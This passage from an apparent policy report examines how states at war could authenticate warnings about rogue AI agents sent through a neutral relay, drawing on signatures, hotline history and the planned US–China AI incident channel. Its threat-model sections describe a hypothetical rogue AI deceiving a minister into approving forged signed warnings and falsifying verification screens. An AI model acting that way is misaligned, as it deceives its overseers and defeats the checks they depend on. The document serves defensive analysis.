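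A and B must use each pair of secret numbers only once. If A used 37 and 58 again to send message 20, the tag would be 91. The forger would then have two equations in two unknowns, and subtracting one from the other gives 8a = −7 mod 101, whose only solution is a = 37. The forger could then easily find b and produce a valid tag for every message on the list. B must also limit the number of attempts, since someone who could submit all 101 tags would get one right.

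The neutral state N, which relays the message, cannot check these tags without the secret numbers, and if it had them it could forge a tag. B already has them, so it could have made up the warning itself. If A later denied sending the note, B could not use the tag to persuade anyone else.

### Digital signatures

Digital signatures remove this drawback, because A signs with its private key and everyone else needs only the public key to check the result.

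The computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised a simple signature scheme in the 1970s. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length and which nobody knows how to reverse. A chooses two long random secrets, one for "yes" and one for "no", and publishes the hash of each. To sign "yes", A reveals the "yes" secret. Anyone can hash that secret and check that it matches the published hash, but only A could have supplied it.

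To sign a whole note, A first hashes the text into 256 ones and zeros. It prepares 256 pairs of secrets, one pair for each position, and reveals one secret from each pair. If N's translator changes a word, about half of the ones and zeros change, and the translator needs secrets that A has not revealed. As with the tags, A can use each set of secrets for only one message.

*Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies SLH-DSA, a related but much more elaborate scheme. SLH-DSA arranges many small keys in trees so that a recipient can check many signatures with one public key. According to the standard, a recipient can show a third party a digital signature as evidence that the claimed signer produced it, a property called non-repudiation.

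N could therefore read A's note and check its signature before agreeing to carry it, but could not alter it. In 1917, by contrast, the Americans carried a telegram they could not read, which proposed giving away part of their territory.

Non-repudiation might also slightly discourage lying, since a signed lie is lasting proof that A sent it, though A could still claim that somebody stole its key. Even an honest A may prefer an unsigned note, because the minister could more easily disown it if it revealed A's spying.

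### Old messages sent again

A signature does not expire by itself, so an old warning would still pass the check if somebody delivered it again months later. An old all-clear would be more dangerous, since it could persuade B to reconnect infected machines during a new emergency.

A can put several defenses in the text before signing it:

- A date and an expiry time let B reject a stale note, provided that its clocks are right.
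- A serial number lets B reject a note it has already received. If number 14 arrives and number 13 never did, B also learns that somebody may have suppressed a warning, which it could not otherwise have noticed.
- The name of the intended recipient prevents N from passing B a genuine warning that A wrote for another country.
- An all-clear should include the number of the warning that it cancels.

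These details have to be inside the signed text, because an honest relay may give A's note a new date and heading, as the German embassy in Washington did when it forwarded Zimmermann's telegram to Mexico.

B can also send A a random number and ask for a signed warning that includes it. An old recording cannot contain a number that B has just chosen. This is the best proof that a message is recent, but the number has to reach A and the answer has to come back, probably through N. B's engineers should start inspecting the data centers in the meantime.

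### Three parties and one liar

B might hope to catch a liar by comparing what A told it with what A told N. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) worked out when this is possible in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. They imagined a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants, any of whom may be a traitor, as may the commander. The lieutenants can compare notes by messenger. Lamport and colleagues wanted a procedure with two guarantees:

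1. All the loyal lieutenants carry out the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they carry out the order that the commander gave.

Suppose A plays the commander and tells B and N whether to close a data cable between them. A tells B to close it, but N reports that A told it to leave the cable open. Either N is lying, or A gave B and N different orders. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which happened.

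This makes the two guarantees incompatible. If A is honest and N is lying, the second guarantee requires B to do as A says, so B must always believe A. N must do the same because, as far as N knows, B could be the liar. But if A is the liar, B will close its end of the cable while N leaves the other end open, which breaks the first guarantee. Lamport and colleagues proved that no exchange of messages can avoid this problem. Without signatures, more than two-thirds of the parties must be honest. Adding an honest fourth state would be enough here, because B, N and the fourth state could compare what A had told each of them and follow the majority.

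With signatures, three parties are enough. N cannot invent an order from A because it cannot produce A's signature. If A signs two contradictory orders, B and N can show them to each other, see that A lied, and fall back on a plan they agreed on earlier.

The result guarantees agreement, but B also needs to know whether the warning is true. A can sign the same false warning to both B and N, and they will agree on it. The proof also assumes that messages arrive and that the parties can detect a missing one. If the only route from A to B runs through N, a signature will stop N from altering the warning but not from withholding it.

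### Keys must arrive before the war

B can check A's signature only if it has A's public key and knows that the key is A's. NIST notes that a valid signature requires further assurances, including assurance of the signer's identity. If A first sends its key during the war, through N, someone at N's embassy could substitute another key and sign any number of warnings that B would accept as A's.

States can exchange keys most safely in peacetime, when diplomats can hand them over in person, as Washington and Moscow did through their embassies for the 1963 hotline. A and B would each want the other's public keys and a sealed booklet of one-time secret numbers for tags. They would also have to keep this material when their embassies closed. Germany burned its codes in Washington and New York after the United States broke off relations in 1917. Burning the material protects secrets but leaves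 nothing for authenticating a warning six months later, so B's foreign ministry should keep its copy at home.

If A and B never exchanged keys, A could still publish one widely, for instance by having its leader read the key's hash on television while its ambassadors gave copies to dozens of governments. A forger would have to interfere with all of these channels at once. But this works only while people can trust the broadcasts, and an AI system that could imitate the leader might publish a rival key on the same day.

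The equipment needs the same care as the keys. For decades, many governments bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG without knowing that American and German intelligence owned the company and had rigged the machines.

### When an AI system can sign for the state

Better mathematics cannot prevent the earlier example, in which a ministry's AI system signs a warning with the minister's key. NIST notes that a signature system depends on the signer's private key staying secret, and that using a product that follows the standard does not guarantee that the whole system around it is secure.

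Governments can keep private keys in special hardware that never releases them, which stops a thief from copying a key. But a rogue AI that controls the ministry's computers doesn't need to copy the key. It can send the device its own text to sign, just as the ministry's ordinary software does. It could also show the minister a note about a trade meeting while sending the device a note about rogue agents to sign.

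A could make this harder by using a signing device with its own screen and no network connection, so that the minister approves the same text that the device signs. It could also divide the key so that, for example, any three of five officials in different buildings must approve a warning. The AI would then have to deceive three people or compromise three devices. However, dividing the key could seriously delay a true warning, which might wait for hours if one official is traveling and two are asleep.

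An AI that controlled the machine B uses to check signatures could display "valid" next to a forgery without A's key, or "invalid" next to a true warning about itself. B should check the signature on at least two machines that have never shared a network, preferably running software from different suppliers.

If A discovers that someone else has used its key, it has to tell B to stop trusting that key. A notice signed with the stolen key is poor evidence, since the thief could have sent it to make B ignore A's real warnings. A would therefore need a second key, kept offline and used only to cancel the first. B would still have to reconsider the warnings it had already received, because A may not know when the theft happened.

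### What AI systems found about signatures in 2026

Unlike the one-time tags, digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that people believe are hard. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind the older signature schemes, RSA and elliptic curves, so NIST published replacements in 2024. One of them, ML-DSA, relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 2026 AI systems began to find weaknesses in this area.

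In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. No production systems used HAWK.

On November 30 Anthropic published a broader set of results on lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed them the same day. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. Structured lattices have extra algebraic patterns that make them faster to use. ML-DSA relies on them, as does ML-KEM, the NIST standard for agreeing on encryption keys.

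"Quasi-polynomial" here means that the running time grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would multiply the work by about 130,000. The same change would multiply the work of an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps by 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number. Making n larger therefore protects these systems much less than cryptographers had thought.

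The constants matter a great deal in practice. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-DSA and ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) says the attacker's quantum computer would have to be noticeably larger than the universe. The two standards also keep n at 256 and add components for extra security, so they do not grow in the way that would favor the new algorithm.

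CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. Anthropic reported no better attacks on these systems using ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices using either ordinary or quantum computers. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organizations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change would be the bigger risk. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

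A separate set of discoveries may matter more to A and B. On December 2, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a statement by US agencies that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not identify the systems. The NSA told operators of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum methods.

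Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, tried to infer what the companies had found. The NSA's list of methods for operators to look for covers the common 256-bit elliptic curves but leaves out RSA and the larger P-384 curve. Valsorda concludes that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. SMBlog interprets the advice similarly, but this is still an inference from a list. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement names no algorithms and does not seem to address the private disclosures. Soghoian also quotes Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, who thinks people are reading too much into the advice.

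If Valsorda is right, an attacker with enough computing power could work out a private key from the public one. With A's private key, the attacker could sign warnings that B could not distinguish from real ones, without entering A's ministry.

A and B can choose from many signature schemes that do not rely on lattices. Federal Register (2024) lists the approved standards, and Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) name nine candidates that NIST advanced to a third round of evaluation in May. The nine candidates come from several branches of mathematics (Project Eleven, *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process*, 2026).

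| Signature scheme | What it relies on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | Structured lattices | NIST standard; the new attack is far from practical |
| FN-DSA | Structured lattices | Chosen by NIST; the new attack is far from practical |
| HAWK | Lattices | Candidate, weakened by the July attack |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | NIST standard |
| Stateful hash-based signatures | Hash functions | Approved, but the signer must keep track of which one-time keys it has used |
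| RSA | Factoring large numbers | Approved, but vulnerable to a large quantum computer |
| ECDSA and EdDSA | Elliptic curves | Approved, but vulnerable to a large quantum computer; the 256-bit versions may be weak already |
| MAYO, QR-UOV, SNOVA, UOV | Equations in many variables | Candidates |
| FAEST, MQOM, SDitH | Proofs that the signer knows a secret | Candidates |
| SQIsign | Maps between elliptic curves | Candidate |

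The signature scheme SLH-DSA looks like a good choice for a warning between enemies. Even its smallest signatures take up nearly 8,000 bytes, which is inconvenient for a website that handles millions of connections but not for a ministry that would send few warnings, if any. State A could print a signature of that size as three square barcodes at the bottom of a paper note.

CIRG recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and designing systems so that people can replace a broken scheme quickly. A could easily combine schemes by signing each warning with both SLH-DSA and ML-DSA. B would require both signatures, since accepting either one alone would let a forger attack the weaker scheme.

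Replacing a broken signature scheme is much harder for enemies at war. If A learns of the break in time, it can use the old key to sign a new one, but B cannot trust that signature once an attacker can forge it. A and B would do better to exchange spare keys for several schemes in peacetime, along with the booklet of secret numbers for one-time tags. N could not check those tags, but no discovery about lattices or elliptic curves would make them easier to forge.

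## Hotline procedures and the new AI incident channel

A valid signature on A's note does not help if nobody in B is on duty to check it, or if B cannot tell what A means by "escaped". Since 1963, governments have tried to prevent such problems by agreeing on hotline procedures as well as equipment. They designed most of these procedures for rivals at peace, so A and B would have to find out which ones still worked when the hotline was down and a neutral ambassador was carrying their messages.

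### The Washington–Moscow link

During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encrypt, send and translate. On June 20, 1963, American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva signed a short memorandum setting up a direct link. Each government promised to keep its end running continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, and a technical annex covered nearly all the other terms.

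The annex provided for teleprinters, which type out text sent along a wire, rather than the red telephone of popular legend. Text gave the leaders time to think and left both sides with a record. It also kept impostors from getting through by imitating a voice, as the man who called Zardari did in 2008. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each supplied the other with machines for its own alphabet.

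The main circuit ran by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, carried the operators' technical messages and could take over if the cable failed. Both governments encrypted their messages with one-time key tapes. Each government made the tapes needed to read its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital.

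Four countries therefore carried messages that they could not read, and two of them, Sweden and Finland, were neutral. This is the nearest precedent for A sending B a sealed message through N. The precedent is imperfect because the four countries only relayed electrical signals, while N's ambassador has to hand over the note in person and may not want to deliver it without knowing what it says.

The hotline's tapes were a one-time pad, so anyone relaying a message who guessed its wording could in principle have changed it. But the receiver could reply within minutes and ask about anything odd. The operators could also check messages with each other over the Tangier circuit, which a relay in Copenhagen did not control. A and B would have neither safeguard if everything went through N, so they would need authentication tags as well as tapes.

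The link's first serious use was in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying toward the ship to investigate, and were not joining the war. The message was useful largely because Moscow could check it quickly. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet and could see where the aircraft went.

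The two sides took turns testing the link every hour. The Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. Regular tests show that the equipment works, and they also let operators learn from silence. Suppose one test in 50 normally fails to arrive and the failures are unrelated. One missing test would mean little, but three in a row would go missing by chance only once in 125,000 times. The cause might be a spy or a farmer's plow, but the operators would know that something was wrong before a crisis began.

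### Fixed forms

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals to exchange notices of events such as missile launches. The centers use a fixed form for each kind of event, with each item always in the same place. *Securing the Signal* (Steins 2025), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, recommends daily exchanges like the centers' to keep a crisis channel working and familiar.

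A form with separate boxes for "suspected" and "confirmed", and an agreed definition of each, would have helped with A's note. A's drafter could not have slipped from "may have escaped control" to "has escaped control" just by changing a verb, because somebody would have had to tick the wrong box. A form printed in both languages would also leave N's translator little to do. One drawback is that a dishonest relay would know exactly where each item was in an encrypted message and could alter it more easily, which is another reason to add a tag.

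The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology, has experience of passing alarms between states. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days. By then, workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Later that year, governments adopted a convention on early notification. The convention requires a state to report a nuclear accident that could send dangerous radiation across its borders, either directly to the countries at risk or through the IAEA. The state must also register a 24-hour contact point.

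Under the IAEA's emergency communication manual, staff who receive a notification check with the registered contact point that it is genuine and clear up anything confusing before passing it on. N could easily do the same by having its embassy call a number that A's ministry had registered before the war, rather than one printed on the note. The call would help establish who sent the warning and what they meant, but not whether the warning was true.

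The convention also lists what a notification should contain. Most of the items have an equivalent for a rogue AI.

| Nuclear accident | Rogue AI |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When and where A's analysts saw the agents, and what they were doing |
| Facility involved | The laboratory or data center the agents came from, if A knows |
| Cause and likely development | Whether anyone was testing the agents, and how fast they are copying themselves |
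| Character and amount of the release | A sample of the agents' code and a count of the copies |
| Weather and water that could carry it | Network connections the agents could use |
| Results of monitoring | Logs, with a list of the systems that could have altered them |
| Protective measures taken or planned | Which of its own machines A has disconnected |

A's note leaves the last row blank. B could learn a good deal from an entry there, because a government that had shut down its own data centers would be making a sacrifice to back its warning, and B might be able to detect from outside that they had stopped running.

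A state that sends a nuclear notification is usually reporting its own accident. Governments are more tempted to hide such accidents than to invent them, so the IAEA can concentrate on confirming who sent the message. A's note is closer to an accusation, since it reports a problem in B's data centers and asks B to bear the burden of dealing with it. B should find the note more believable if A also admits that the agents escaped from one of A's own laboratories, though even that admission could be an excuse for an attack.

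### A correct code word on a false alarm

At 9:33 a.m. Eastern time on February 20, 1971, an operator at the US national warning center in Colorado sent radio and television stations the wrong teleprinter tape instead of a routine test. The tape ordered them to stop their normal programs and broadcast an emergency announcement. It also included the correct code word for a real alert, "hatefulness", which matched the list that stations kept in a sealed envelope, so checking the word made the false alert appear genuine.

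Many stations ignored the order or failed to notice it, often because they were expecting a test. This was careless, but it was reasonable to infer that an alert at test time was probably a mistake. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a real emergency happens once in 20 years, at a random moment, and operators send the wrong tape once in 5,000 weekly tests. Over 20 years, that would produce about 0.2 false alarms at test time. If the test period lasts ten minutes a week, the chance that the real emergency begins during one is about 0.001. An alert that arrives at test time is therefore about 200 times as likely to be a mistake as to be real.

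An enemy could exploit this by attacking at test time. A and B would do better to vary their test times and make tests look so different from warnings that nobody could confuse the two.

The center took 40 minutes to cancel the alert. It sent several cancellations with the wrong code word or format before it sent a correct one, with the word "impish", at 10:13. Until then, a station that obeyed the rules had to treat the emergency as real. B should be stricter with an all-clear than with a warning, but this would cause similar delays, so A and B should rehearse cancellations as often as alarms.

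### Threats and silence

A hotline can lose its value because of how one side uses it, even when the connection itself works. During the Syrian civil war, American and Russian forces had a deconfliction line, a direct connection for keeping their aircraft and troops out of each other's way. According to Steins, it worked well at first, but Russia gradually began using it for vague threats, and each side came to doubt the other's sincerity. Russia eventually warned the Americans to leave a position it was about to attack, and they replied that they were staying. Russia misjudged their intentions and attacked anyway, suffering dozens of casualties.

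Steins appears to describe the battle near Khasham on February 7, 2018. James Mattis, then the US defense secretary, told the Senate that April that the Russian command in Syria had assured the Americans that the attackers were not its people. After receiving that assurance, the Americans destroyed much of the attacking force with aircraft and artillery. The force included Russian mercenaries, so the Russian command may have lied, told a legal half-truth or not known who was there.

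A would give B a similar assurance by saying that nobody controlled the agents in B's data centers. B cannot see who gives the agents orders, but it can hold A to what that statement implies. If the agents are not A's, A should not object when B deletes them or shows their code to other governments so that they can delete the agents too. If A secretly controlled the agents, it would lose a weapon, but that wouldn't deter it from lying if the agents had already done what A wanted.

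Sometimes the other side does not answer. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives several examples. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island in 2001. The two countries also have a Defense Telephone Link, but a call requires 48 hours' notice. In the hypothetical case, A's note reached B's crisis committee through N in 36 hours.

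China left the defense link dormant, without ever formally suspending it, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022 and again after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Steins sees this sort of silence as a tactic, and points to a Chinese working paper that supports better crisis communication only once the broader security situation has improved. If B took that view, it would be least willing to talk when A most needed an answer.

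Silence is also hard to interpret. A would not know whether B's leaders were angry, were still arguing or had never received the note. A and B could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing that a duty officer will always send a receipt, and that the receipt does not commit the government to anything. B's leaders could then refuse to speak to A without making A wonder whether somebody had suppressed the warning.

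### Fingerprints, faces and voices

Steins proposes that crisis devices identify the sender by voice, fingerprint, eye or face before transmitting a message, mainly to guard against AI-generated impersonations. Steins rates voiceprints as easy for different countries to adopt, but only moderately secure and at high risk of misuse. Iris and retina scans get the best ratings for security and risk of misuse. Fingerprints come close and would be easier to adopt.

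The ratings are Steins's own judgments, though voice cloning has made the low rating of voiceprints seem justified. Software may catch some clones that fool human listeners, but a forger could keep testing clones on the same software until one passed.

The other scans have a more basic weakness for B. A's minister puts a finger on a reader in A's capital, and B receives a message that the finger matched. B has to trust the reader, but a rogue AI that controlled it could report a match when nobody was in the room. If A sent B the scan itself, B would need a copy of the minister's fingerprint for comparison. That copy would give A's enemy the means to imitate the minister, and a fingerprint, unlike a key, can't be replaced.

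Scanners also reject some authorized users. If a scanner wrongly rejected 2% of them, and three officials had to approve each warning, about 6% of true warnings would fail at the first attempt. The officials would need a fallback, such as a password, and a forger would target that instead.

Biometrics still make sense inside A's ministry as one of several locks on the device that signs warnings, because they would make a stolen device harder to use. Steins also suggests attaching preset codes to particular messages, such as "No launch detected". Codes would help A and B more than biometrics, because a code for "AI agents out of control, origin unknown" would mean the same thing after translation, and N could deliver it on paper.

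### The US–China channel

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks left out export controls on chips, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) described the system as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. The Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報) reported in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) that the plans included an emergency hotline, and that the two sides wanted a common understanding of major risks such as AI agents that had escaped control.

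Presidents Trump and Xi approved the idea when Xi visited Washington later that week. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), is almost identical but refers to "AI incidents". Neither government defined "incident". "SI" and "AI" currently mean the same thing, but in a crisis an official looking for a reason not to respond could argue that a swarm of fairly ordinary agents was not superintelligent.

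The governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which will meet in November. The Chinese statement adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the one-page statement light on details.

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but described it as still to come.

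EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports Bessent's view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. On that description, each state would use the channel to report its own incidents, as with the IAEA's. China could use it to report that a Chinese model had escaped. It is less clear whether China could use it to warn that a model of unknown origin was running in a data center in Virginia, the equivalent of A's note.

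Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Its account does not mention the channel. Bessent described the result differently the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

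That pledge could matter for rogue AI warnings because it should mean that a person decides how to respond to them. It would be dangerous for either side to let software shut down a network or launch a strike as soon as an alert arrived.

By early December the two governments had not said what would trigger an alert, who would staff each end of the channel, how the receiver would check that a message was genuine, or what the receiver should do next. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Code words should stay secret, but Washington and Beijing could safely publish their triggers and message format. The 1963 memorandum and its annex were public, down to the cable route and the embassies that would deliver the key tapes, and this did no harm because an eavesdropper still lacked the tapes.

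### The IAPS design

Elmgren and Koh published provisional recommendations for such a channel in 2026, before the September agreement. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model's gradual decline in performance, would not count.

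The proposed channel would be voluntary and non-binding, and would carry only technical facts about incidents. Its three tiers would draw on the distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Staff would fill in a shared template and keep the channel working through regular non-emergency exchanges. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise urge Washington and Beijing to talk regularly.

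Elmgren and Koh want civilians to run the channel, because governments are quick to cut military contacts when relations worsen. In one possible arrangement, the State Department would lead for the United States, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. The American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center offers a model for combining expertise, since a State Department official directs it and a senior military officer is the deputy.

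The channel would not be for assigning blame, exchanging intelligence or arguing about AI policy, so A would have to rewrite its note almost completely. The list of addresses came from spying on B's networks, and the claim that nobody controls the agents is about who is responsible. A could still describe what the agents do and send a sample of their code. That note would be less persuasive, but also less useful to a liar, who needs B to switch off particular machines.

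A harder problem is that Elmgren and Koh would send clearly hostile incidents, meaning those a government has attributed to a state, to other channels. A government may not know at first whether a state is responsible, as in the RAND exercise. If it waited to find out before using the AI incident channel, it would lose the days when a warning could help most. Their proposal excludes only "clearly" hostile incidents, so governments could sensibly use the channel whenever there is serious doubt.

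Elmgren and Koh also concede that neither country has a well-developed system for reporting AI incidents at home. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to connect the intrusion to its own agents, so Washington could not have sent an accurate notification sooner, even with a perfect channel. They would still start building the channel, because it would be cheap and the risks are growing quickly.

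Elmgren also co-wrote a broader IAPS proposal with Godek, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. It models the dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. In this standing dialogue, the two countries would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterward. It would include both military and civilian subgroups. Including the military is in slight tension with the preference for civilian hosts, although a civilian office could still run the alert line.

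Reviews might do the most to discourage lying, because a government that expected to explain its evidence to the other side's engineers six months later would have more to lose from a false alarm. Two states at war, like A and B, would probably have to postpone the review until the fighting stopped, which would weaken the deterrent.

### What would survive a war

The proposals for the US–China channel assume that the two governments are still talking. If a war closed the direct line and N took over, some features would still work with little change and others would become useless.

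| Feature | With N carrying the messages |
|---|---|
| Direct circuit | Gone, along with answers in minutes |
| Keys exchanged in advance | Still work, if both sides kept their copies at home |
| Fixed forms and preset codes | Still work, and leave N less to translate |
| Receipts | Still work, if N's embassy brings them back |
| Call-back | Slow, unless a second neutral state offers another route |
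| Regular tests | Possible, if N will deliver routine messages on a timetable |
| Technical experts at both ends | Can talk only if N hosts a meeting or a call |
| Biometric scans | Worth something to A's ministry, nothing to B |
| Restriction to incidents that are not hostile | Breaks down, because B will suspect A of causing any incident |

Regular tests deserve more attention than they would probably get in a war. Suppose A gives N's embassy a sealed envelope for B every morning. On most days it contains a coded "nothing to report", padded to the same length as a warning. Each message has a serial number and a tag. N cannot tell which envelopes contain warnings, and neither can a spy or a rogue AI on N's network, so none of them knows which to suppress. If any of them suppresses a message at random, B will notice the missing number.

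The timetable would delay a warning by half a day on average, if emergencies arose at random hours. A could send an extra envelope at once, but that would reveal to everyone on the route that something had happened. Daily deliveries would also burden N, and the embassy might insist on reading what it carried. A could satisfy N by signing the messages and leaving them unencrypted, but the warnings would then be easier to identify and suppress.

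A and B could hardly negotiate any of this once they were at war. The 1963 hotline agreement provided a backup radio circuit through Tangier in case somebody cut the cable. A neutral state could serve as a similar backup for an AI channel, perhaps one with experience like Switzerland's in carrying notes between Washington and Tehran. Both governments would ask that state in peacetime to stand by, and would give it the blank forms and the telephone numbers of the officials to call.

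## When the go-between is doubted and true warnings are rejected

Even if a neutral state had prepared in peacetime to pass on warnings, with the forms and telephone numbers ready, B might still reject a true warning from A. B's committee would be on guard against tricks, especially if it had caught A lying before. It could object to the sender, the go-between or both, but these are separate objections. A sender with a motive to lie may be telling the truth, and an ambassador with poor judgment may still repeat a message correctly. The governments that rejected true warnings in 1941 and 1950 had reasonable grounds for some of their doubts, but they were disastrously wrong.

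### China's warning through India, 1950

By the start of October 1950, United Nations forces under American command had driven the North Korean army back to the 38th parallel, the old line between the two Koreas. The United States did not recognize China's Communist government and had no embassy in Beijing. On October 3 Zhou Enlai, China's foreign minister, called in the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. Two days later Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, summarized the warning that had reached Washington: China would send troops to defend North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did.

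American forces crossed within days. From the middle of the month, Chinese divisions moved into Korea without Washington or its commander, General MacArthur, knowing, according to a US Army history reproduced in Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*.

Officials had some reason to doubt Zhou's motives. He had already made a vaguer threat in public, which China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported the day before he saw Panikkar. The United Nations was also about to vote on a Korea resolution, and President Truman wrote in his memoirs that the message had looked like an attempt to blackmail the delegates. China would have risked little by bluffing and could have used the same words.

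Truman doubted Panikkar because, he wrote, the ambassador had often played the Chinese Communists' game and was not an impartial observer. That was a fair reason to discount Panikkar's own predictions but a poor reason to doubt that Zhou had made the threat, because a diplomat Beijing liked was the sort of person it would ask to deliver it.

Panikkar, or someone else who relayed the warning, may even have made it clearer. In the summary of the Chinese record in Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou says that China would "take charge of the issue" if the Americans crossed. In Webb's version, China would send troops. The difference could also come from edits Beijing may have made to the Chinese text, which it published in 1990.

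Washington did try to check Panikkar's warning. Webb asked American missions from Brussels to Hong Kong for information about Chinese intentions, and told them not to reveal the source of the report. That protected Panikkar, but it created a risk of double counting, because a mission might hear the same story from an Indian diplomat and report it as new evidence. In Kirk (1950), *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador in Moscow passes on earlier reporting from Panikkar, which had reached him through the Indians, London and a British colleague. Kirk also cites confirmation from a Dutch diplomat, which was worth much less if the Dutch had also been talking to Panikkar.

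The position of China's army was better evidence, because it did not depend on anyone's honesty. More than two-thirds of the troops that later crossed the border had been near it, in Manchuria, since July. China could have put them there either to bluff or to invade, so their position could not settle whether it would act on the threat, but it did show that China was able to.

Washington also knew that someone else might be behind an Indian message, because it had recently arranged one itself. In September it wanted India to urge Beijing to stay out of the war. Henderson (1950) reported in *The Ambassador in India (Henderson) to the Secretary of State* that a senior Indian official agreed that Panikkar should present this as India's own view, since that would be more effective. This approach probably was more effective, but a government that uses a neutral country this way has less reason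 to take that country's next message at face value.

Events proved Panikkar's warning right, but this did little to make his next one more credible. In February 1951, with China now fighting in Korea, Zhou summoned him again and said that the conflict was likely to spread. Penfield (1951) reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Penfield) to the Secretary of State* that the British Foreign Office's general reaction was to dismiss this as more propaganda from Zhou.

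### Britain's warnings to Stalin, 1941

In spring 1941, when Britain was at war with Germany but the Soviet Union was not, Churchill sent Stalin a message that Diamond, writing for the Warfare History Network, dates to April 3. Churchill wrote that he had "sure information from a trusted agent" about German movements after March 20, according to the text in Weapons and Warfare. The real source was British codebreaking, which he could not reveal. His warning was true but gave a false source, as A's note might if A wanted to hide its spying on B's networks.

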